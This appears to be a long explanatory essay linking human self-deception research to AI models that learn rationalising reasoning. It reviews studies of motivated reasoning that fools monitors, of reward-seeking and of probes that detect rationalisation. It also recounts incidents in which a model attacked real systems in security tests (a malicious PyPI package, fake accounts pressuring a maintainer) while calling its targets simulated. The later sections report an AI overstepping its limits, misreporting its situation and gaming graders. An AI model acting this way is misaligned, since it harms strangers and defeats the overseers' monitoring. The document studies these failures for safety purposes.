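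Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one cooperator recognises another who fails to recognise her. Franssen still finds the argument defective because it applies only to a single newcomer choosing a disposition among people whose rules are fixed. If everyone chooses at once, nobody can take r, the proportion of cooperators, as given.

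The toxin problem arises here too. Once the other merchant's goods have arrived, a cooperator would gain by turning into an opportunist. If she can foresee that she will, a good reader can foresee it too. Danielson's programs avoid this because their code fixes in advance how they will respond. A person would need a disposition to cooperate that she can't drop once the goods arrive.

### Emotions as evidence of trustworthiness

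The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions serve this purpose. Suppose a merchant would feel guilty about cheating, and that the guilt would be as bad for her as losing 4. If she keeps her goods after receiving the other trader's, she ends up with 9 − 4 = 5, so she prefers to trade honestly and get 6. Unlike the person facing the toxin, she still has a reason to carry out her intention when the time comes. Anger can work similarly. If thieves know that someone would go to court over a stolen briefcase, even at a cost greater than its value, they have a reason not to steal from her.

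Others have to be able to detect the emotion. Frank points to blushing, tone of voice and facial muscles that few people can move at will. These signals are credible because they are hard to fake. In Gauthier's terms, they keep q low. The merchant doesn't need to decide to feel guilty. Natural selection or her upbringing may have given her a conscience partly because others reward people who visibly have one. Her guilt is still real, and she will feel it even when nobody is watching.

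Frank doesn't expect opportunists to disappear, because reading people takes effort. Suppose a cooperator gets 6 from working with another cooperator, and can be sure of finding one if she inspects potential partners, which lowers her payoff by 1 to 5. If she trusts a random partner instead, she gets on average 6 multiplied by the share of cooperators, which is more than 5 once cooperators make up over five-sixths of the population. Above that level she stops inspecting and opportunists prosper. Below it she inspects, and opportunists can pair only with each other. The population therefore settles at about 83% cooperators.

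### Self-deception as an aid to deceiving others

The same pressure can reward false beliefs. People who believe a falsehood can repeat it without showing the signs that would give away a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved for this reason. They add that it spares people the mental effort of keeping track of a lie, and that others may punish an honest mistake less than a deliberate deception. It also lets people show more confidence than the facts support, which brings social advantages.

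An old objection to the idea of self-deception is that nobody can be both deceiver and deceived, since the deceiver has to know the truth. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that a person's conscious memories and attitudes can differ from their unconscious ones. They also count selective evidence gathering as self-deception. Someone who stops looking as soon as the evidence suits her may never learn the unwelcome facts.

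Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, considers the theory powerful but overapplied. Pinker reserves the term "self-deception" for minds that hold both an accurate and an inaccurate representation, which excludes mere error. Pinker thinks self-deception is useful only when there is an audience trying to detect deception. If overconfidence merely helped people attempt difficult things, natural selection could have made them bolder without giving them false beliefs, which have drawbacks because people act on them.

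The theory also depends on people being reasonably good at catching liars, since otherwise believing your own lies would gain you little. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, acknowledge that people in laboratory studies generally detect lies only slightly better than chance, but suspect that people do better with spouses or job applicants. Even sympathetic commentators noted that most of von Hippel and Trivers's evidence concerned what happens within one person's mind. To test the theory, researchers needed to find out whether the prospect of persuading someone changes what people privately believe, and whether the changed belief makes them more persuasive.

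### An experiment on confidence

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested both steps with 288 participants in Munich. Everyone took an intelligence test, and the researchers placed them in anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants, the "contestants", that they could earn €15 later by convincing "employers" face to face that they had done well on the test. The other half heard nothing about this.

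All participants then privately stated how likely they were to be in the top two of their group. The researchers paid them more for accurate answers, so exaggerating could only cost them money. Since half of all participants were in the top two, accurate answers would average about 50%.

| | Contestants' average belief | Control group's average belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points |
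| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |

The first result barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049) and is no longer significant if one control participant, who gave a 5% chance, is excluded. The follow-up result is stronger (p = 0.006). The researchers also looked there for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or appearing consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

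For the second step, the researchers needed to change people's confidence without changing their ability. They showed each contestant a ball whose colour had a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether she was in the top two, so some contestants became more or less confident by chance. The control participants then acted as employers and interviewed the contestants in short rounds, like speed dating. Each contestant said in one sentence how likely she thought she was to be in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study her face and body language.

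Each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence raised an employer's estimate that she was in the top two by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Most of this effect remained when the researchers accounted for the number she stated, which suggests that employers also responded to how she looked or sounded.

The two steps together support von Hippel and Trivers, but they imply a small benefit. Four to six points of extra confidence, at 0.32 points each, would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points out of 100. The experiment also didn't test the whole chain from self-deception to persuasion, because the confidence that persuaded employers came from a randomly misleading ball, after the contestants had already deceived themselves.

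In a third of the sessions, employers first read a three-minute tutorial on detecting lies. These employers' estimates seemed to follow contestants' real performance rather than their confidence. The researchers consider this result hard to interpret because the ball happened to mislead very few contestants in those sessions, so they couldn't separate confidence from ability.

### How long the state lasts and what it affects

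A mental state that someone acquires because it will be read may or may not last after the reward arrives. Kavka's scanner can correctly detect at midnight that you intend to drink the toxin, but by morning you have the money and can reconsider. The merchant with a conscience would still feel guilty about cheating after the other merchant's goods had arrived. To predict what either will do, a reader has to know what will sustain the state after she stops looking, and she can't learn that from the scan.

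A belief or intention formed for an audience can also affect choices that the audience never sees. The contestants in Munich became more confident because they expected to meet employers, but that confidence first influenced a confidential answer that no employer would read, and on which exaggeration could cost them money. Frank's merchant would send her goods even if she could withhold them without anyone ever finding out. An AI system could be in a similar position without having chosen it, if training gave it whatever beliefs or concerns its readers rewarded. To test whether a model can also take on an internal state on request, researchers have begun to measure how far models can control their activations.

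Pinker's disagreement with von Hippel and Trivers affects how a reader can catch a false belief of this kind. If the agent still holds an accurate version, a reader who inspects it well enough could find both versions and compare them. If the agent avoided the unwelcome evidence from the start, it holds no accurate version, and the reader has to check the belief against outside evidence, as the researchers in Munich did with the test scores.

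## How training produces biased reasoning that reads as sincere

The contestants in Munich became overconfident because they expected to have to persuade someone. An AI model can learn to write equally self-serving reasoning without that expectation. Ordinary training is enough if it rewards a behaviour that somebody later forbids.

### From a reward to an excuse

Suppose the billing agent's developer trained it by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted thousands of practice tickets, an automated grader scored each attempt, and the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader checked only whether the agent had closed the ticket, but the adjustments made the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning that led to the result.

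Some of that reasoning dwelt on risks and some played them down. An agent that has just written that a risk is serious will more often leave the ticket open, because what it does next depends on what it has already written. Attempts that play down risks therefore earn more rewards, even though the grader never reads the reasoning. Here are some invented numbers for 100 attempts:

| | Closed the ticket (rewarded) | Left it open |
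|---|---|---|
| Reasoning plays down a risk | 30 | 10 |
| Reasoning gives the risk full weight | 15 | 45 |

Suppose one round of training multiplies the probability of each rewarded attempt by 1.22 and of every other attempt by 0.82. The share of attempts that play down the risk then rises from 40% to 44.8%, since 30 × 1.22 + 10 × 0.82 = 44.8. If training continued this way until the agent closed every ticket, the share would reach two thirds, because 30 of the 45 rewarded attempts play down the risk.

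Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If T is the average level of a trait, s is how strongly one attempt shows it, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's probability, then for any trait that can be scored from the text alone:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

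In the example, the average of ω × s is 0.448. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.40, leaves the rise of 0.048. The reward enters the formula only through ω, so a trait can spread merely because it tends to occur in attempts that score well.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a toy system of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. They kept the reward the same and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good responses. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no response showed it at the start, but this limit is unlikely to protect a language model, because the model learns from people's writing, which is full of excuses.

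They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. Only correct answers earned a reward, and the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The formula closely predicted how much each model's susceptibility to wrong suggestions changed during training. This supports the mechanism, though the model was small and following a suggestion is a simpler trait than finding excuses.

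Suppose the company deploys the billing agent with a rule in its prompt against changing payment code without first checking older accounts. Its weights still incline it to close the ticket, and other training has taught it to discuss any rule in its prompt. It can follow both habits by writing a paragraph that considers the rule and concludes that the change complies. For example, it might write that the tests already covered a representative set of accounts. It can do all this without thinking about the head of engineering or planning to mislead her.

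### Rules that contradict the training

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll created this conflict deliberately. They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and rewarded it for one behaviour. They then gave it a "constitution", a list of written principles in its prompt, that asked for the opposite. There were five tasks:

| Task | What training rewarded | What the constitution asked for |
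|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Considering intent and risks, and avoiding harm |
| Risky | Recommending a safe, middling outcome | Recommending a gamble |
| Safe | Recommending a gamble | Recommending the safe outcome |
| Now | Recommending a larger, later benefit | Recommending the immediate one |
| Later | Recommending an immediate benefit | Recommending the larger, later one |

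Each task had 230 to 238 training examples and about 60 test examples. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training example, and the researchers used the highest-scoring responses as good examples and the lowest-scoring as bad ones. They penalised responses that didn't separate the reasoning from the answer, but did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

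As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and wrote more elaborate justifications for departing from it. In one case, the constitution favoured long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate option, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year". In another, a model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would raise awareness of racism by making people angry.

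To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the constitution, the request and the reasoning, then score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score on each of the five tasks rose over training.

One of the two researchers checked the judge by scoring 50 examples from one task by hand. The researcher's scores matched the judge's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5. When the researchers tried the small Llama model as the judge instead, they disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

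The prompt may have encouraged the excuses. On every task except HarmBench, it asked the model to say what it thought was the right answer before working through the principles, which could lead it to defend an answer it had already given. The researchers therefore also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution. Compliance was better on average, but in most settings it still fell during training while motivated reasoning increased.

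Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on a single small model, and every training example rewarded the unwanted behaviour. A commercial developer is unlikely to train on such data, and Howe and Carroll ask whether a dataset with 5% bad examples would produce the same bias 5% of the time or not at all. The tasks also didn't require written reasoning, so it is unknown whether the bias would be weaker on harder problems that do.

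### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

The researchers next used an untrained copy of the same Llama model as a monitor. They asked it twice whether each response followed the spirit of the constitution, once with the reasoning shown and once without. They counted the cases in which the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The number of these cases rose over training on all five tasks.

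One would expect some of that rise from any unreliable monitor, because the models broke the constitution more often as training went on, which gave the monitor more violations to misjudge. The count also leaves out cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would have done better overall without the reasoning. But it does show that a reader with enough evidence for the right verdict can reach the wrong one after also reading the reasoning.

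The reasoning fooled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. The bias was therefore visible in the text to a capable enough reader. Howe and Carroll object that developers usually use monitors much smaller than the models being monitored, because larger ones cost too much to run on everything. Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger monitor doesn't solve this, because a small monitor that accepts an excuse won't flag the case as doubtful.

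Another remedy would be to penalise bad reasoning during training. However, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning can teach it to conceal misbehaviour. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), Hu, Ward and colleagues instead propose confining what a model learns from attempts flagged as cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also removed cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. The method hasn't been tested on biased reasoning.

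### Predicting a rationalisation before the model writes it

The judge in these experiments read only text, so it couldn't tell whether the reasoning led to the answer or merely justified it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the difference in the activations of three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B).

They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, then sorted the responses by comparing the two answers. If the hint pointed to B, the main categories were:

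| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| B | B | Aligned |
| A | A | Resistant |

The hint might be an expert's opinion, a label hidden in the formatting of the question, or an answer the researchers had written into the conversation as if the model had already given it. For the first two kinds, they discarded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. In the remaining responses, a reader sees an argument for B and can't easily tell whether the model would have chosen B anyway.

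They trained probes to recognise the motivated cases at two moments, just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. For comparison, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-nano the full text, identified the hint, and asked whether the model would have answered differently without it.

| Method | What it had to go on | Telling motivated from aligned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Early probe | Activations before any reasoning | About as good as the monitor |
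| Monitor | The question, hint, reasoning and answer | Baseline |
| Late probe | Activations after the reasoning | Better than the monitor, though by less for Llama |

The early probes were also tested on the harder task of picking out motivated cases from all the others, including the resistant ones. Given one motivated case and one other case, they ranked the motivated one higher 65 to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is good enough to help choose which runs to examine, but an overseer who blocked every flagged run would block many honest ones.

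Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to an answer early and then write a justification for it. The early probes are consistent with this, but they might be detecting something simpler. A model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to take a hint, so a probe that detected uncertainty would also predict motivated cases quite well. The researchers say they don't yet know which features the probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

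The comparison also gives the probes an advantage. They learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kinds of question and hint, whereas the monitor had only its instructions. The monitor was also a small model, GPT-5-nano, and in the constitution experiments a larger monitor did much better than a small one.

In a separate test, the researchers trained probes to recover which answer the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20 to 25% by chance. In one set of Qwen's responses, the accuracy of a probe at the most informative layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle, and returned to 95% near the end. The hint seems to become prominent again as the model settles on its answer, even if the text never mentions it.

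This bears on Pinker's disagreement with von Hippel and Trivers about whether a self-deceiver still holds the accurate version of the facts. The activations of these models often retain a trace of the influence that the written argument omits, so an inspector can compare the two. However, the probes also recovered the hint when the model had not followed it, so finding the hint in the activations shows only that the model still represents it, not that the hint determined the answer.

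### Models that learn to please their grader

The convenient reasoning described so far did not require the model to consider its audience. In the constitution experiments, models even argued against their current instructions and for what an earlier grader had rewarded. Training can also produce a model that keeps track of who is scoring it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, it behaves just like a model that does what they intend. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about their graders.

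The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy then behaves as the grader in its documents prefers, the model is seeking reward. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less informative, since a capable model might recognise a test. The researchers validated the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

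They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
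|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a reward. On 14 coding evaluations of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the researchers set other parties against one another, such as users against OpenAI's leadership.

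vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how much a developer trains a model, and on what. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes it likelier. A trick for one task helps only on that task, but working out what the grader wants helps on all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which would help researchers to test arguments like this one.

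None of these experiments tested whether a model tailors its reasoning to whoever reads it. Højmark and colleagues measured actions, and the late version of o3 often stated its choice in its chain of thought. In some transcripts, versions of o3 wrote that they would disregard the user to satisfy the grader. A model tailoring its reasoning to reassure an overseer would have left that out.

The same paper nevertheless gives two reasons for concern. It counts a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, so a reward-seeking model that knows a monitor reads its reasoning has a reason to treat that reasoning as something to be scored. It also shows that such models don't always mention the grader when they act on it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts,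 then, they took such actions without writing about the grader.

### Whether "motivated" is the right word

Howe and Carroll borrow the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology, where it describes people who want a particular conclusion and emphasise the reasons for it. A language model may have no desires. It learned to write by predicting text, and when a text states an answer and then lists principles, it usually goes on to explain how the answer satisfies them. On this view, the model's excuses are pattern completion, and calling them motivated encourages overseers to look for an intent to deceive that the model doesn't have.

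*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside a model that sit between its input and its choice of words, without implying that the model feels or wants anything. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) writes that the field's current language is probably hindering its progress. Betley proposes the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside the AI that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence during training.

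The experiments give the objection some support. Mirtaheri and Belkin planted three kinds of hint, and the most effective was an answer written into the conversation as if the model had given it. Nobody had rewarded the models for choosing that answer, yet they often adopted it and argued for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin also call reasoning "motivated" whenever a hint changed the answer. But a model that defers to an expert may be responding sensibly to evidence, in which case its fault is not disclosing that it deferred.

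Pattern completion explains the constitution experiments less well. On the questions about risk, the researchers trained copies of the same model in opposite directions. Each copy argued for the side its training had rewarded, even though its constitution asked for the other. Training had made the weights favour one conclusion, which is enough to meet the "driven towards" condition in the definition of biased reasoning used here. In most settings, the bias also persisted when the prompt no longer asked for an answer first, although the model may still have settled on one before it wrote anything.

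A direct test would be to give a trained model the answer its training discouraged and ask it to explain how that answer fits the constitution. If it argued for that answer as well as for the rewarded one, the training would have changed only which answer it chose, and its excuses would be ordinary completion. An overseer might then get more balanced reasoning by asking for arguments on both sides. If the model's arguments were consistently better for the rewarded answer, the bias would extend to how it weighs evidence, and even when asked for both sides, it would make a weaker case against that answer than it should.

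## The Claude Mythos 5 incidents and the monitor that was persuaded

In the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, attacked real companies and a real programmer in two separate security tests. It wrote in its chain of thought that its targets were part of a simulation. Howe and Carroll had to train a small model to produce convenient reasoning, but nobody set out to produce it here. Anthropic and AISI had the full transcripts, so their researchers could restart the model from chosen points, change the evidence it saw and ask it questions.

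### Two security tests that reached the real internet

Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". They measure how well a model can hack, so testers switch off the safeguards that would normally stop it.

An outside company built one of the exercises for Anthropic. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 decided to reach its target by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It eventually managed to publish the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically examine new packages. One of the systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to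 enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Two other Claude models, Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model, also attacked real systems in the same company's exercises. They are useful comparisons because they justified their attacks differently. An early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems in these exercises, but Anthropic has studied that case only briefly.

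The other Mythos 5 incident happened at AISI in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human rejected the code, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but considers the incident serious.

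The model plainly deceived the maintainer, but whether it also misled its overseers is a separate question. In its chain of thought, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the PyPI incident on 30 July. At the time, Anthropic thought the model had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, which would make the incident closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

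The main evidence came from fresh instances of Mythos 5. The researchers showed them each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original reasoning, the model clearly said the system was real for only three of its actions (1%). It treated the results as part of the simulation for 72% and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

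Part of this gap is reasonable. The fresh instances had no context, whereas a model whose instructions say it has no internet access should begin by expecting a simulation. But enough evidence should overcome that expectation. Suppose the model starts out 99.9% sure that everything is simulated, and each real-looking result is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The run lasted 1,881 actions, and just ten independent results of this kind would make the two possibilities about equally likely, because they would multiply the odds of a real system by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

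The results weren't independent, though, because a thorough enough simulation would explain all of them. Mythos 5 kept returning to that explanation. After finding several real web domains, it wrote that it was in a "very elaborate" simulation of the internet, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. An agent with this theory can explain away any realistic detail, so it needs to look for evidence a simulation couldn't easily fake. Mythos 5 never tested its theory systematically.

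The research model tested at length whether it was in a simulation but still reached the wrong conclusion. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while fresh instances read 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40%, just after the system had replaced the transcript with a summary to save space. This suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own work helped sustain the belief, although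 an earlier replacement had the opposite effect.

When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%.

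The model's answers also seemed to depend on who would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but takes it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people.

Other AI models classified most of the answers in these experiments, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check them all by hand. The researchers have more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 13% versus 27%, than in any single percentage.

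### Changing the evidence without changing the behaviour

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. The researchers tested this by resampling from the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. They edited the preceding results to look more real or more simulated, for example by adding real or fake certificate information.

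| Evidence added | Wrote that the target might be real | Took actions outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |

The model noticed the evidence and wrote about it, but acted outside the exercise about as often. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless".

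When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This makes it hard to dismiss the belief as a pretext, since a model that didn't care whether its targets were real would have had no reason to change its behavior.

One simple explanation for both results is that the model was willing to continue unless it was certain that it would do real harm. Moving it from slight to serious doubt would then change what it wrote but not what it did, while certainty would stop it. If so, its main fault was recklessness about a risk it could see, and its confident statements about simulation made that risk look smaller than it was.

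Opus 4.7's stated belief had more influence on what it did. It wrote that the company it was attacking was real but that the exercise permitted the attack. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect, since it already believed this. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it interacted with the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was just reading. A prohibition in the user's instructions cut the share to zero. Opus 4.7 was careless in believing it had permission, but changing the evidence for that belief changed what it did.

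The researchers inserted a conclusion into the research model's chain of thought at the point where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed off in every run when the inserted text stated that the environment was real, in none when it stated that the environment was simulated, and in 14% when the insertion was neutral. The conclusions this model wrote about its situation therefore affected its actions, even though biased reasoning had helped to produce those conclusions.

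The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 was also continuing simply because it had already started. They inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the message and the action. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

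### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic then used NLAs, which describe activations in words, to look for doubts that the model hadn't written down. In 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its chain of thought or other output. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA description contained a sign that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. For instance, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

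A second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, gave a similar hint. Words that express uncertainty, such as "probably", scored slightly higher than usual at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

These signals could mean that the model privately suspected the truth. But NLAs sometimes produce false descriptions, and "real" is ambiguous. The model might represent a convincing copy of a payment page as real in the sense that it works like a payment page, while still believing that someone had built it for the exercise. Even if the signals reflect doubt, they appeared in only about a fifth of the actions examined.

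The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 wrote that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 (4%), the NLA output repeatedly described rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's benign reading is that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and would probably have carried on with the task afterwards, so the NLA may simply have been describing the text.

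A comparison for the research model partly addresses this. The same kind of signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on with its task. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. One would expect this pattern if the tool had detected rationalisation, but one would also expect it under the benign reading, since a model that stops does not have to justify continuing. Anthropic regards the activation evidence for Mythos 5 as inconclusive on its own.

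### How the reasoning persuaded a monitor

Anthropic's offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions to look mainly for catastrophic sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. Anthropic ran it on the PyPI transcript to see whether it would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the chain of thought, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it and left the user's messages, the actions and their results.

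To judge whether the agent was doing something harmful, the monitor had to determine whether the agent's targets were real. Publishing a malicious package on the real PyPI is an attack on strangers, but publishing it on a copy may be a legitimate part of an exercise. The agent repeatedly gave the same answer to this question in its chain of thought, and the monitor accepted it. The actions and their results contained enough evidence for a better judgement, as the higher flag rate shows.

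In the constitution experiments, a larger monitor rejected nearly all the excuses that fooled a small one. Here the monitor was a powerful model and was still persuaded, so capability alone was not enough protection. This may be because the monitor and the agent, which came from the same developer, found the same arguments convincing. AISI later found that Opus 4.8 makes many of the same invalid arguments as Mythos 5 when it does the exercise itself, though less often.

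An overseer who always hid the chain of thought from the monitor would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the research model's attack. When the monitor saw only the research model's actions, it flagged nothing. With the reasoning included, it would have caught the attack, but only because the model eventually realised what it had done and wrote about the harm.

Anthropic also tested safeguards that were not running during the exercises:

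| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Caught, after the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | None flagged |
| Auto-mode classifier, which judges each action before it runs | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
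| Cyber classifiers, looking at actions only | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% | More than 40% |

The cyber classifiers protect Anthropic's released models from people seeking help with hacking, and a single flag can end a session. They would have stopped all three incidents, but testers switch them off because the instructions alone would have triggered them and stopped the exercises too. The auto-mode classifier, from Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, is better suited to catching an agent that exceeds its instructions. It performed poorly on the research model, possibly because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had instructions not to block those.

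Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, reliably catch all of these behaviours. Anthropic built the monitors after learning of the incidents, so catching these behaviours is weaker evidence that they work than catching an unfamiliar failure would be. The simplest protection would have been to disconnect the exercise from the internet, as Anthropic had intended.

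### AISI's replication

AISI studied its own incident separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first summarised the incident transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into such a summary and continues from it. The unedited summary described real people as "personas", so a model continuing from it would treat that earlier mistake as an established fact.

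The researchers replaced that wording with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise, and one that the attack would have consequences for real people. From each version, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. When the researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

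This gap between answers and actions doesn't necessarily mean that the model was lying. Nobody asked the attacking copies whether they were about to harm anyone, and a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise overlook. Across the models that attacked, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A monitor looking for signs that the model had weighed the harm and dismissed it would have found nothing to flag in many of those runs.

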